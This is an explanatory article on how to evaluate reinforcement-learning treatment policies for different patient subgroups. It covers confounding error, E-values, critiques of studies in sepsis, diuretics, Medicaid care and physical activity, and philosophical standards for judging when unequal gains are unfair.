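For a single decision, a simple formula gives the error from one hidden factor, if its effect on risk doesn't depend on treatment:

error = extra risk × (share of the whole group with the factor − share of the weighted patients with it)

In the example, frailty adds 40 points to mortality. Half of the older patients are frail, but only 20% of the older patients who received the drug are, so the error is 40 × (0.50 − 0.20) = 12 points. For younger patients, the corresponding shares are 10% and 2.7%, so the error is about 3 points. An analyst who doesn't know these numbers can try a range of plausible values in each group and report which ones would reduce the gain to zero.

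The errors can add up when the analyst compares groups. If each group's estimated gain could be wrong by 3 points in either direction, an estimated difference of 5 points means the true difference could be anywhere from −1 to 11, before allowing for chance. Errors can also accumulate over many decisions, which requires more complex bounds.

The E-value expresses the same idea as one number. VanderWeele, Ding and Mathur (2019), in *Technical Considerations in the Use of the E-Value*, define it as the minimum strength of association that a hidden factor would need with both treatment and outcome to explain away a result. For a risk ratio RR above 1, the formula is

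E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

A risk ratio of 2 gives an E-value of 3.4. Rhee reports an E-value of 18.4 for the gain of +0.0101 and argues that even a result this robust can be false if the reward itself is confounded. But the 18.4 mostly reflects statistical precision, because it comes from a non-standard formula that converts the gain divided by its standard error into a risk ratio, here about 9.4. *Coordinated outcome-wide analytic methodology for multi-wave analyses of the global flourishing study* instead converts the size of the effect. The usual conversion of this kind turns 0.06 points of disability into a risk ratio of about 1.03, which gives an E-value of about 1.2, so even a weak hidden factor could have explained the gain.

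E-values can also be calculated for differences between subgroups. *Progression-free survival outcomes of PARP inhibitors in ovarian cancer* reports an E-value of 3.5 for a drug effect that seemed to vary with patients' vulnerability. To explain away this variation, a hidden factor would also have to be unevenly distributed across both treatment and vulnerability. The paper names doctors' prescribing preferences and patients' general fitness as factors whose associations might be strong enough.

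A higher E-value in one group doesn't mean its result is less biased. In the frailty example, comparing treated with untreated patients gives an E-value of 3.1 in the older group and 2.4 in the younger one. Yet the older group's result has four times the error, because frailty triples mortality and strongly affects who receives the drug.

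## What have published studies found across patient subgroups?

Published evaluations that report results by subgroup mostly find a benefit in every group and no clear difference between groups, but the evidence for this is weak. OVISS, the vasopressin study, could have detected only very large differences. A study of steroids in sepsis found almost identical gains at every level of severity, but those figures probably reflect the evaluation model more than the patients. Other studies compare groups' outcomes under current care or the policy's recommendations for them, neither of which measures a gain. Rhee's analysis of the Korean stroke registry and the GIOPE search in sepsis records, both described earlier, were also inconclusive.

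### What OVISS could have detected

Kalimouttou and colleagues compared men with women, patients under 65 with older ones, and three racial groups (Black, White, and other or unknown). They found no significant difference in how often the rule recommended vasopressin or in its evaluation results. They report the estimates for each group only in a supplement. They describe no correction for multiple comparisons in their statistical methods, but a correction would only have made a significant difference harder to find.

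The overall result indicates how large a difference the study could have missed. The gain of 31 reward points has a 95% interval of 15 to 52, which corresponds to a standard error of about 9.4. Men made up 56% of the external validation patients. If every patient provides the same amount of information, the standard errors are about 12.6 points for men and 14.3 for women, and their difference has a standard error of 19. The same calculation for race gives even wider margins:

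| Comparison | Patients in the smaller group | Difference needed for significance (reward points) |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men, all external data | 4,474 | 37 |
| Black and White patients, all external data | 1,064 | 61 |
| Black and White patients, eICU only | 86 | 215 |

The smallest of these differences is larger than the average gain. If men gained 38 points and women 22, the test would have had about 13% power to detect that difference. The study therefore provides some evidence against an extreme difference between the sexes, such as men gaining 70 points and women losing 20, but almost none against a moderate one.

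The 628 patients in the internal validation set had an estimated gain of 15 points, with an interval of −48 to 129, so the rule might have harmed them or helped them four times as much as the average patient. Any subgroup of about that size would probably have a similarly wide interval.

The racial categories are also crude. "Other/unknown", which made up 45% of the patients used to learn the rule, combines Asian, Hispanic and Native American patients with those whose race wasn't recorded, so the category's average may not describe any of these groups.

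The researchers didn't group patients by weight or comorbidity. Splitting the pooled patients by Charlson comorbidity score would not have worked well, because the average score was 2 in Pennsylvania and 5 in the other two external datasets. A cut-point at 4 would mostly separate Pennsylvania from the other two, so a difference in gain could come from the hospitals rather than comorbidity. An analyst would need to compare patients with high and low scores within each dataset, then combine the results.

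The overall association with survival also depended on the analysts' choices. The odds ratio for death when care matched the rule was 0.81, but it rose to 0.91 (0.79 to 1.11) when they gave slightly less weight to later rewards. The association was not significant when they used two-hour steps or weighted the parts of the reward equally. The E-value was 1.46, so a fairly weak unmeasured factor could explain the association. Such a factor, like frailty in the earlier example, could also distort the comparison of old and young patients.

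### Nearly identical gains in a steroid study

Glucocorticoids are steroid drugs that reduce inflammation, and trials have produced conflicting results on whether they help in sepsis. In *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) learned a dosing policy from 3,070 patients in MIMIC-IV, the Boston database, and tested it on 372 patients in eICU. Each day for up to a week, the policy chooses a dose from zero to more than 400 mg of hydrocortisone or its equivalent.

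They used fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) and divided patients by their organ failure score (SOFA) at the start:

| SOFA score at the start | Gain, MIMIC-IV | Gain, eICU |
|---|---|---|
| 6 or lower | +0.093 | +0.111 |
| 7 to 10 | +0.099 | +0.117 |
| 11 or higher | +0.092 | +0.107 |

The article also describes gains by age, sex, blood pressure and several other characteristics as "generally positive" and gives the figures in a supplement. Its main text reports no test of the differences and no correction for the number of groups.

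The estimated gains differ by at most 0.007, less than one would expect even if the true gains were equal. The researchers held back 20% of the MIMIC-IV patients, about 614 people, or roughly 205 in each of three equal severity groups. With 38.6% mortality and rewards of +1 and −1, the average recorded reward in two groups of this size would differ by about 0.1 by chance alone. Gains can vary less than average outcomes because the policy and clinicians often choose the same dose. But differences this small suggest that the outcomes within each severity group had little influence on that group's estimate.

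Using one FQE model for all patients could have produced this pattern through the smoothing described earlier. It would not necessarily do so, because the SOFA score was one of the model's 17 inputs and a neural network can learn that a treatment's effect varies with the score. Fitting a separate model to each group would have helped show whether the gains were really equal.

Another reason for doubt is that the overall gain was similar in MIMIC-IV (0.10) and eICU (0.11), although the policy changed first-day steroid use much more in eICU. The policy would have reduced the share of patients given steroids on the first day from 62.8% to 55.4% in MIMIC-IV and from 46.5% to 21.5% in eICU. If the benefit came mainly from avoiding unnecessary steroids on the first day, the gain should have been much larger in eICU. This comparison is only suggestive because the policy also changes doses and treatment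 on later days, but the model may be giving the policy roughly the same advantage whatever the policy recommends.

### Values too high for the reward

The values in the steroid study also fail a basic check against the recorded outcomes. With +1 for survival and −1 for death, the average reward under clinicians' care should be 0.614 − 0.386 = 0.23 in MIMIC-IV. Zhang and colleagues give it a value of 1.84:

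| | MIMIC-IV | eICU |
|---|---|---|
| Mortality | 38.6% | 32.3% |
| Average reward for survival and death | 0.23 | 0.35 |
| Estimated value, clinicians' policy | 1.84 | 1.71 |
| Estimated value, learned policy | 1.94 | 1.82 |

A reward of +1 or −1, given once, can't average more than 1. The researchers also tried a second reward, which adds at most 0.10 per day for a falling SOFA score and at most 0.05 for a fall in high blood sugar, but these additions are too small to close the gap. The median patient started with a SOFA score of 6, and bringing it down to zero would earn about 0.15 in total. The median blood sugar was too low to earn anything. With these additions, the average under clinicians' care would still be about 0.4.

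The values are also in the wrong order, because the clinicians' policy has a lower value in eICU than in MIMIC-IV even though more patients survived in eICU. The article doesn't discuss either problem or specify which reward its table of values uses. Values can become too high if the model keeps adding future reward after a patient's last day, or if its errors build up over repeated fits, but this is only a guess.

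Zhang and colleagues connect their values to survival in one way. They used a second model to predict each patient's total reward under current care, sorted patients into 20 groups by that prediction, and found that more patients survived in the groups with higher predictions. The model can therefore distinguish patients with a good prognosis from those with a poor one, which is a different task from estimating how much a change in treatment would help. A gain of 0.10 would mean 5 more survivors per 100 patients if the values were on the correct scale, but they aren't, so the gain can't be reliably converted into a number of lives saved.

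The published confidence intervals are too narrow. The interval for the learned policy in MIMIC-IV is about ±0.025, whereas the average recorded reward across all 3,070 patients would have a margin of ±0.034. An estimate for a policy that nobody followed can hardly be more precise than an average of recorded rewards.

The choice of patients is another problem, because the study included only people who received a steroid at some point and had at least three days of data. It therefore left out patients who never received steroids, although they are the most natural comparison for a policy that recommends fewer steroids. It also left out people who died in the first days. If most of them had high SOFA scores, the sickest group contains mainly patients who had already survived the most dangerous period.

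### Groups defined by what happens in hospital

Loop diuretics are drugs that make the kidneys remove excess fluid, for example from the lungs. In *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea*, Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025) studied when to give these drugs to patients who need extra oxygen. They learned a policy from 29,765 stays at a Michigan hospital between 2015 and 2018 and tested it on 6,805 stays from 2019. Each day the policy recommends whether to give a diuretic, based on which of 60 clinical states the patient is in.

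The policy departs from usual care much less than most sepsis policies do. In 36 states, where the choice seemed to make little difference, it leaves the decision to clinicians. In 22 others, it recommends what most clinicians already did. It differs from the majority choice in only two states, where it always recommends a diuretic, which clinicians gave about a third of the time. Because the policy stays so close to what clinicians did, the effective sample size was 3,168, nearly half of the test set.

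Under weighted importance sampling, estimated mortality fell by 0.5 percentage points, from 6.2% to 5.7% (95% interval for the reduction −0.03 to 1.05). In the 2,152 stays that included at least one day in either of the two disputed states, it fell by 1.6 points, from 3.8% to 2.2% (0.4 to 2.8), with an effective sample size of 550. This is about 35 fewer deaths in the whole test set and 34 fewer in the disputed stays. Nearly all of the benefit seems to come from the disputed stays, although weighted estimates for groups don't have to add up to the overall estimate.

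This helps locate the benefit, but patients who enter a disputed state aren't a baseline subgroup, because earlier treatment can affect who enters one. The group also excludes patients who died before reaching such a state. Mortality was 3.8% in the disputed stays and, by subtraction, 7.3% in the others. An analyst could avoid the problem by starting the evaluation on the day a patient first enters a disputed state. That state would then be a baseline characteristic, and the evaluation would estimate the gain from that day on.

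Patients in the two disputed states were 69 or 70 years old on average, compared with 63 in the whole population, and had somewhat poorer kidney function. Lee and colleagues didn't test whether older patients would gain more, as these averages might suggest, and ages varied widely within both states. Their main article doesn't report gains by age, sex or race, and its significance tests compare the policy with clinicians, not patient groups with each other. Even with this unusually good overlap, the gains for men and women would need to differ by more than about 1.1 percentage points, roughly twice the average gain, for the difference to be significant.

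In the Oxford doctoral thesis *Dynamic Treatment Regime for Electronic Health Record*, Luo (2025) argues that researchers should routinely evaluate treatment policies in separate groups of patients. The thesis presents the 17,550 sepsis evaluations discussed earlier and gives more detail on the 12 subsets, which Luo defined by how fast and how unevenly a patient's early-warning score (NEWS2) changed in hospital.

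The thesis includes several policies that ignore the patient's condition, which makes it possible to see how large a false difference between groups can be. One of them, the "weight policy", chooses treatments at random, in proportion to how often clinicians used them. With the early-warning reward and weighted importance sampling, the results were:

| Policy | Apparent gain, whole test set | Apparent gain, patients with fast but uneven recovery |
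|---|---|---|
| Random, in clinicians' proportions | +0.61 | +0.03 |
| Random, all treatments equally likely | +0.55 | +0.27 |
| Conservative Q-learning | +0.29 | +1.51 |

In the first row, the policy appears to work well in general but not in patients who are recovering fast. This pattern is more likely to come from noise or bias in the evaluation, because the policy does not use any information about the patient.

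The third row is the result mentioned earlier as the clearest advantage for reinforcement learning. Its apparent gain is several times those of the random policies, so the error behind their gains doesn't fully explain it. With a doubly robust estimator, however, the policy that always gives the maximum dose had the highest estimated value in the same group. Luo reports no test of whether the gains differ between groups. The policies that ranked first most often in the whole test set did not always rank first in the subsets. Evaluating a random policy in every subgroup takes little extra work, and an apparent gain for that policy suggests that the estimates for that group may be unreliable.

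### When the comparison is between outcomes

Some studies report how well each group does, which is different from how much a policy would help it. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Adaptive Conformal Offline Reinforcement Learning for Fair Population Health Management*, used data on 168,126 people covered by Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people with low incomes. Their policy helps care coordinators choose among nine actions, such as how to contact a patient or whether to refer them to a specialised service. It first sets aside situations with a high predicted risk of an emergency visit or hospital admission, then learns which action to prefer in the rest. Emergency visits and admissions lower the reward, so a number closer to zero is better:

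| Group | Average total reward |
|---|---|
| Women | −0.184 |
| Men | −0.195 |
| Under 35 | −0.188 |
| 65 and over | −0.196 |
| Black | −0.150 |
| White | −0.177 |
| Other race | −0.218 |

The difference between men and women was significant (p < 0.001), as were the differences between each named racial group and "other", but the difference between the oldest and youngest groups was not (p = 0.086). Basu and colleagues describe these tests as an audit, not as confirmation of any hypothesis, and mention no correction for multiple testing.

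These numbers appear to be averages of what happened in the records, so they would be the same for any policy. If the policy raised the average reward by 0.02 in both sexes, men would still be 0.010 behind. If it raised the average by 0.03 in men and 0.02 in women, the two groups would end up with nearly the same average. The table would be the same in both cases. An FQE comparison in a smaller sample found similar values for the new policy and for one that imitates the coordinators, so there was no clear overall gain to divide among the groups.

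The comparison between the sexes is also flawed because the researchers counted everyone of unknown sex as male. They call this conservative, but it could create a difference or hide one. For example, if 20% of the "men" were people of unknown sex with an average reward of −0.236, not far below the average for "other" race, the remaining men would average −0.184, the same as women. The article doesn't report how many people this affected. In addition, the two sexes add up to 168,126, the number of patients, but the age groups and the racial groups each add up to about 266,000, perhaps because some rows count periods of care instead of people.

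Even as a description of current care, the results are hard to interpret. Black patients had the best average, meaning they had fewer recorded emergency visits and admissions. They may have been healthier or had more difficulty getting care. A separate "unknown" category and a measure of health that doesn't depend on hospital visits would make such an audit more informative.

EMJ's *Reinforcement Learning Improves Coronary Artery Disease Decisions* describes a study of the records of more than 41,000 adults with narrowed heart arteries. Under physicians' policies, women had lower expected rewards than men. The learned policies generally had higher expected rewards than physicians' policies and recommended bypass surgery more often. EMJ gives no effect sizes.

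The comparison of learned policies with physicians comes closer to showing a subgroup gain, because it compares the learned policy for each sex with the care that sex currently receives. However, the researchers trained separate policies on women's and men's data, so even if each policy helps its own group, it is still unknown whether a single policy would help both.

*Personalized decision making for coronary artery disease treatment using offline reinforcement learning*, an earlier article on the same disease by Ghasemi, Greenberg and colleagues, reports improvements in expected reward of up to 32%. Such percentages are a poor way to compare groups because, like relative cuts in mortality, they depend on where each group starts. They also change if the researchers add the same constant to every patient's reward, even though this doesn't affect which policy is better. Differences in reward,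 or preferably in survival, avoid this problem.

### When the comparison is between recommendations

Lin, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Precision Physical Activity Prescription via Reinforcement Learning for Functional Actions*, are unusual in reporting results by BMI. They used step counts and health measurements from 205 participants in All of Us, a large US research programme. Every 90 days, their policy recommends how many steps a person should take on their least active, middling and most active days. The results for the most active third of days were:

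| BMI group | Actual steps, more than | Recommended steps, more than | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal (18.5 to 25) | 10,680 | 11,497 | 817 |
| Overweight (25 to 30) | 9,453 | 12,466 | 3,013 |
| Obese (30 or more) | 8,701 | 13,853 | 5,152 |

The policy also recommends that people of normal weight walk less on their least active days, and that people with obesity walk more on every kind of day. The recommendations differ less by age and sex, with up to about 3,000 extra steps in all groups.

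The policy would therefore change behaviour most in people with obesity, but they wouldn't necessarily benefit most. Extra steps might do little for their health, or many of them might be unable to walk so far. A policy's recommendations help identify groups that can't benefit much because their care would hardly change, but they aren't enough to judge whether a large change is good or bad.

The reward makes the BMI results especially hard to interpret. Lin and colleagues took its weights from a model of mortality in older adults with diabetes, in which low weight predicts higher mortality. The reward subtracts 0.03 points for a BMI of 30 or more, nothing for 24 to 30, 0.20 for 22 to 24, and 0.42 for 18.5 to 22. Someone whose BMI fell from 31 to 23 would therefore lose reward, other things being equal, though most of the participants, whose average age was 55, would probably not consider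 that a poor result. The reward also penalizes very high step counts. Walking an average of 12,000 steps a day instead of 8,000 lowers the reward by 0.16 points, about five times the penalty for obesity.

The significance tests compare recommended with actual steps within each group, not one group with another. For example, the recommended increase on middling days was significant in people over 60 but not in the younger groups. As with the gains of men and women discussed earlier, this isn't evidence that the age groups differ. The researchers developed a version of FQE for policies of this kind, so they could have estimated a gain for each group, although with 56 men in the study, the estimate for men would have been imprecise.

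### What a trial could add

In a randomised trial, an analyst could estimate a subgroup's gain by comparing its patients treated under the learned policy with those given usual care. This comparison would not need importance weights or a model of future rewards, and randomisation would avoid the confounding that can distort every estimate above.

Small groups would still be a problem. If half of the patients in the vasopressin trial in Utah and Idaho were women, one sex would have to gain about 11 percentage points more than the other for the trial to have 80% power to detect the difference. That is twice the average difference the trial can detect.

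Some trials test policies that keep learning during the trial. *Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions* describes two examples: Oralytics, which sends prompts to encourage toothbrushing, and MiWaves, which aims to reduce cannabis use in people aged 18 to 25. Both update their policies with data from people already taking part. A subgroup result from such a trial would be an average over several versions of the policy. If few older people joined early on, the policy might work badly for them at first and better later, and the average might not describe either period. A policy learned from past records stays fixed during a trial, so its subgroup results are easier to interpret.

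### The studies side by side

The table lists what each study compared. Only Lin and colleagues used BMI groups in their main results, and no study used a comorbidity index as a main grouping.

| Study | Policy and data | Groups | Measure | Test between groups | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalimouttou and colleagues | When to add vasopressin; 10,217 external patients | Sex, race, age | Gain, by weighted importance sampling | Yes, no correction reported | No significant difference |
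| Zhang and colleagues | Daily steroid dose; 3,070 and 372 patients | SOFA score | Gain, by FQE | None reported | +0.092 to +0.099 in MIMIC-IV, +0.107 to +0.117 in eICU |
| Lee and colleagues | Daily diuretic; 6,805 test stays | Stays with a disputed state | Gain, by weighted importance sampling | No, only against clinicians | Mortality 1.6 points lower, against 0.5 overall |
| Luo | Fluids and vasopressors in sepsis; ten policies | 12 patterns of change in NEWS2 | Policy values, by several estimators | None reported | Best policy varied by group, reward and estimator |
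| Basu and colleagues | Care coordination; 168,126 people | Age, sex, race | Apparently recorded outcomes, not gains | Yes, no correction reported | Women −0.184, men −0.195 |
| Coronary study described by EMJ | Treatment of narrowed heart arteries; over 41,000 adults | Sex, hospital site | Expected reward, with separate policies for each group | Not described | Women lower than men under physicians' policies |
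| Lin and colleagues | Daily steps; 205 people | BMI, age, sex, blood sugar, blood pressure | Recommended and actual steps, not gains | No, only within groups | Largest increase in people with obesity |

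## When are unequal gains unfair?

People could know exactly how much each group gains from a policy and still disagree about whether it is fair. *What is Fair?* (2024), a review of machine learning in health care, broadly defines a fair model as one that does not discriminate against any individual or group, which leaves open whether a policy is fair if it helps everybody but helps some groups more. The usual fairness measures don't resolve this, because most of them compare groups' prediction errors or decision rates rather than how much patients gain. According to a summary by cancer.fr (2026) of a review by Matos (2025), *Fairness metrics in clinical predictive AI*, researchers developed only 19 fairness measures specifically for health care, and only one of those was for clinical use.

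An invented example makes the disagreement concrete. A hospital can adopt one of three policies for two groups of patients, who make up 80% and 20% of the total:

| | Survival, larger group | Survival, smaller group | Gap (points) | Extra survivors per 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current care | 80% | 60% | 20 | |
| Policy 1 | 86% | 61% | 25 | 48 + 2 = 50 |
| Policy 2 | 82% | 64% | 18 | 16 + 8 = 24 |
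| Policy 3 | 82% | 62% | 20 | 16 + 4 = 20 |

Policy 1 has the largest average gain (5.0 points, compared with 2.4 for policy 2) but widens the gap between the groups. Policy 3 gives both groups the same gain, yet it is no better than policy 2 for anyone.

### Six standards

| Standard | Requirement | Best policy |
|---|---|---|
| No group made worse off | No group's survival falls below its level under current care | All three pass |
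| Equal gains | Every group gains the same number of points | Policy 3 |
| Equal final outcomes | The gap in survival is as small as possible | Policy 2 |
| Priority to the worst-off group | Benefits count for more in the group with the lowest survival | Policy 2, if they count for enough |
| Largest total benefit | As many patients as possible survive | Policy 1 |
| Equal shortfall | Each group ends up equally far below the best survival it could achieve | Policy 1 or 2 |

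The rule against making any group worse off is close to a principle from economics. As the philosopher Temkin notes in *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, many economists think it irrational and wrong not to make some people better off when nobody else loses. But a hospital can't use the rule to choose among these three policies, and the rule takes current care as the baseline, however poor that care is. It would also reject a policy with survival of 90% in the larger group and 59.9% in the smaller one, which saves about 80 lives per 1,000 patients, because survival in the smaller group falls by 0.1 percentage points.

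One argument for equal gains is that a hospital with a new policy is handing out a new benefit. *Equality or Priority?* (Parfit, 1995) describes the view that equal shares are the default, so anyone who gives more to some people than to others needs a moral reason. But this standard ignores where each group starts. Whether gains count as equal also depends on the scale. Policy 3 lowers the death rate by two percentage points in both groups, but this is a 10% reduction in the larger group (from 20% to 18%) and only a 5% reduction in the smaller one (from 40% to 38%).

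People who want equal outcomes compare how well off each group ends up. Temkin defends the idea behind this view, that it is unfair for some people to be worse off than others through no fault or choice of their own. The main difficulty is that a hospital can also close a gap by harming the group that does better.

Utilitarians want the largest total benefit, whoever receives it. That makes policy 1 the best of the three, but a policy with survival of 88% and 58% would be better still. It would save 64 more lives in the larger group and lose 4 in the smaller one, for a net gain of 60 per 1,000 patients.

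Parfit's *priority view* holds that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. He begins with a case from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who imagines having one healthy child and one with a painful handicap. A move to the suburbs would help the healthy child substantially more than a move to the city would help the other child. Nagel thinks helping the second child is more urgent, though other considerations may outweigh this. In the hospital's case, policy 1 saves 32 more lives than policy 2 in the larger group and 6 fewer in the smaller one. Policy 2 is therefore better only if a life saved in the smaller group counts more than about 5.3 times (32/6) as much as one saved in the larger group. The strictest version of the view, called maximin, considers only the worst-off group, so it would choose policy 2 even if policy 1 saved everybody in the larger group.

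Parfit accepts that the view doesn't specify how much extra weight to give, and that people must use their judgement. Applying the view to groups raises another problem, because a patient who dies in the larger group is as badly off as one who dies in the smaller group. The extra weight makes sense only if a low chance of survival is itself a way of being badly off.

The priority view also faces objections when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose that one treatment gives every patient an even chance of 4 or 16 more years of life, and another gives everyone 9.5 years. If priority to the worse off means scoring each outcome by its square root, the first treatment scores (2 + 4)/2 = 3 and the second 3.08. The view therefore favors the second, although the first gives every patient half a year more in expectation. Ord (2015) shows in *A new counterexample to prioritarianism* that the view can even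 recommend acts that are worse for everyone in expectation and also increase inequality. Otsuka and Voorhoeve (2009) object in *Why it matters that some are worse off than others* that the view treats a trade-off within one person's life like a trade-off between different people.

Equal shortfall compares each group with what it could achieve. The United Nations Development Programme uses this idea in its Gender Development Index, which assumes that women can live five years longer than men and measures each sex against its own maximum. If the best achievable survival is 90% in the larger group and 66% in the smaller one, policy 1 leaves shortfalls of 4 and 5 points and policy 2 leaves 8 and 2, so policy 1 is much closer to equality. But if both groups could reach 90%, the shortfalls are 4 and 29 points under policy 1 and 8 and 26 under policy 2, so policy 2 is closer. The choice between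 the policies therefore depends on the best survival each group could achieve, which nobody has observed.

### The levelling-down objection

If a hospital insists on equal gains and chooses policy 3 over policy 2, four more people die per 1,000 patients, all in the group that was already worse off, and nobody benefits. Insisting on equal final outcomes can cause far more deaths. A policy with 64% survival in both groups would remove the gap, but 144 more people would die per 1,000 patients than under policy 2, all in the larger group.

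Parfit calls this problem the Levelling Down Objection. If inequality is bad in itself, its disappearance must be an improvement in at least one way, however it happens. Blinding everyone who can see would then be an improvement in one way, even though it would not help the blind, and many people find this impossible to believe.

Most egalitarians reply that equality is only one of the things they value. One way to express such a mixed view is

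score = overall survival − λ × gap

where λ is the number of points of overall survival that a reduction of one point in the gap is worth. Overall survival is 81.0% under policy 1 and 78.4% under policy 2, and the gaps are 25 and 18 points, so policy 2 scores higher if λ exceeds 2.6/7, or 0.37. Lowering survival by one point in the larger group reduces overall survival by 0.8 points and the gap by 1 point, so it improves the score only if λ exceeds 0.8. Someone whose λ lies between 0.37 and 0.8 can therefore prefer policy 2 to policy 1 without ever wanting to harm the larger group for the sake of equality.

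Parfit (2012) doesn't think this reply is enough. He argues that a moral theory should also be right about which facts make an outcome better, and the mixed view still counts the smaller gap as a good feature of a policy that only causes deaths.

Temkin accepts that implication, though he would not blind anyone, because he thinks equality isn't all that matters. He attacks the assumption behind the objection, which he calls the Slogan. The Slogan is that one situation can't be worse than another in any respect if it is worse for nobody. He argues that many people already reject this. If wicked people started to fare much better than they deserve, while good people fared as well as before, this would be worse for nobody, but those who believe in desert would think it bad in one respect. Temkin adds that most supporters of the priority view also reject the reasoning behind the Slogan, because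 they think an outcome is better when a benefit goes to a worse-off person instead of a better-off one, even if the benefit is the same size.

Another reply is to object to inequality only when it results from wrongdoing. Parfit calls people who hold this view deontic egalitarians. They don't have to see anything good in levelling down, because they can hold that a worse-off group has a claim to be raised to the level of others but no claim that others be brought down.

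None of these positions recommends policy 3 over policy 2 all things considered, unless equal gains count for more than lives. Preferring a policy like policy 3 is still an easy mistake to make in practice. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, find that most fairness measures capture only differences between groups. Such measures don't show whether a gap closed because one group improved or because another got worse.

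They also argue that levelling down can insult the people it is supposed to help. When a court ordered Jackson, Mississippi, to desegregate its public swimming pools, the city closed them all, and in 1971 the US Supreme Court let the closure stand. This left Black and white residents equally without public pools, but it also made clear that the city would rather have no pools than shared ones.

Mittelstadt and colleagues do see a possible use for temporary levelling down, where a model is kept out of use until its developers make it work for everyone. For policy 1, this would mean 50 more deaths for every 1,000 patients treated during the delay, 48 of them in the larger group. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how likely it is to produce a better policy, and how much better that policy would be.

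### How gains come to be concentrated

Suppose policies 1 and 2 are two doses, A and B, of the same drug. If the patient's recorded state doesn't distinguish the two groups, a learning algorithm has to recommend one dose for everyone. Most algorithms maximise the average reward, and a point of survival in the larger group adds four times as much to that average as a point in the smaller group. The algorithm therefore chooses dose A, without anyone intending to harm the smaller group.

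If the recorded state does distinguish the groups, the algorithm can recommend dose A for the larger group and dose B for the smaller one. Survival is then 86% in the larger group and 64% in the smaller, and 56 more patients per 1,000 survive than under current care. Each group does at least as well as under any of the three original policies. The gap is 22 points, compared with 18 under policy 2, but narrowing it to 18 would mean lowering the larger group's survival by 4 points without helping the smaller group. A hospital should therefore look for a policy like this before it debates how to trade one group's survival against another's. Sometimes no such policy exists, for example when the groups compete for the same intensive care beds.

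A group can also gain less because the records contain too little about it. THIS Institute's *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction* cites COAG, a study of blood-thinning drugs. Some tools that set the dose from a patient's genes worked well for people of European ancestry but missed important variants common in African Americans. Cautious learning algorithms add to the problem because they avoid treatments that rarely appear in the records. More treatments are rare in a small group, so the policy often repeats current care for that group, which then gains nothing.

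A third cause is a reward that measures the wrong thing. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra help with complex health needs. Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same risk score. The algorithm predicted the cost of a patient's care, not illness, and less money was spent on Black patients because access to care was unequal. Correcting the bias would have raised Black patients' share of those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. The algorithm didn't use race as an input, and the bias largely disappeared when the researchers had it predict health instead of cost (mlib, *The doctor's blind spot*).

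The same thing can happen to a learned policy. Suppose two patients are equally ill, but one's care costs $10,000 a year and the other's costs $6,000 because she has trouble getting appointments. A support programme would reduce each patient's illness and costs by a fifth. If the reward is money saved, the policy gives the only open place to the first patient, because that saves $2,000 and helping the second would save $1,200. The Medicaid policy that Basu and colleagues studied may have a similar weakness, because it earns less reward for helping people who rarely reach a hospital.

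A subgroup check that uses the same reward can't reveal this problem and may make it look like fairness. If two groups each save $1,000 per patient, but a dollar of spending reflects twice as much illness in one of them, that group's health improves twice as much. *Algorithmic bias in health care extends far beyond fairness metrics* (GMJ News, 2026) reports that an editorial in *The Lancet Digital Health* takes this broader view of bias and calls for hospitals to address biased training data and the settings in which they use AI.

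### Biology or past care?

The smaller group's survival of 60% might reflect a more aggressive form of the disease or years of late diagnosis. The cause matters a great deal to deontic egalitarians, because they see no injustice in an inequality that nature produced. Parfit illustrates their position with a gust of wind that blows goods out of someone's hands and scatters them unequally. Nobody has been partial, so they see nothing to correct. Unlike the wind, a hospital that introduces a policy is responsible for how the new gains are distributed, even if it had no part in the original gap.

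The cause of an inequality makes no difference to people who think inequality is bad in itself or who give priority to the worse off. For them, a patient with a 60% chance of survival has the same claim to help whatever the cause. The cause can determine which policy is fairest under equal shortfall, which compares how far each group falls below its best achievable survival. If biology limits the smaller group's survival to 66%, policy 1 comes closest to equality, but if better care could raise it to 90%, policy 2 does.

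Analysts often can't identify the cause of a gap from the records. Suppose that adjusting for organ failure on arrival reduces the gap in survival from 20 points to 5. The remaining 5 points may understate the effect of care, because patients whom a doctor refers a day late arrive with more organ failure, so the adjustment also removes the effect of the delay. A hospital's records usually start at admission, so a more aggressive disease and a slower referral can look identical in them.

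Data on the time from first symptoms to treatment, or direct tests for the genetic variants that affect a drug, would help separate the effects of biology from those of past care. Analysts could also compare the groups in places where both get prompt care, but overlap will be poor if hardly anyone in the smaller group does. Biology and past care can combine, for instance when a disease progresses faster in one group, so that a delay does more damage.

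### Sex and race as inputs

The two-dose policy can be used only if the recorded state distinguishes the two groups, which may mean including sex or race. THIS Institute describes algorithmic fairness as not treating people differently because of racial bias, gender or income unless there is a valid clinical reason. By that definition, a different dose for women is fair if women's bodies handle the drug differently.

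Critics worry that a policy will turn past discrimination into a rule. An earlier example involved clinicians who gave a drug to half of all men at random, but to women only if they looked very ill, which nobody recorded. Suppose now that the drug lowers everyone's mortality by 5 percentage points. With equal numbers of men and women, the records would show these death rates:

| | Treated | Untreated |
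|---|---|---|
| Men | 20% | 25% |
| Women | 35% | 10% |
| Everyone | 27.5% | 17.5% |

An algorithm that took these figures at face value would treat all men and no women if it had sex as an input. Mortality would be 20% in men and 25% in women, although treating women would have lowered theirs to 20% too. The critics are right that this is unfair. But without sex as an input, the algorithm would treat nobody, and mortality would be 25% in both sexes. Removing the input makes outcomes equal by harming men, without helping women. The underlying problem is that the data don't record how ill the patients looked.

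Leaving a characteristic out of a model may not remove its influence. *Research integrity and data ethics in AI-driven integrated healthcare* (2026) describes a study in which models identified patients' race from chest X-rays with high accuracy, although their developers had neither programmed nor expected them to. The cost algorithm also disadvantaged Black patients without using race.

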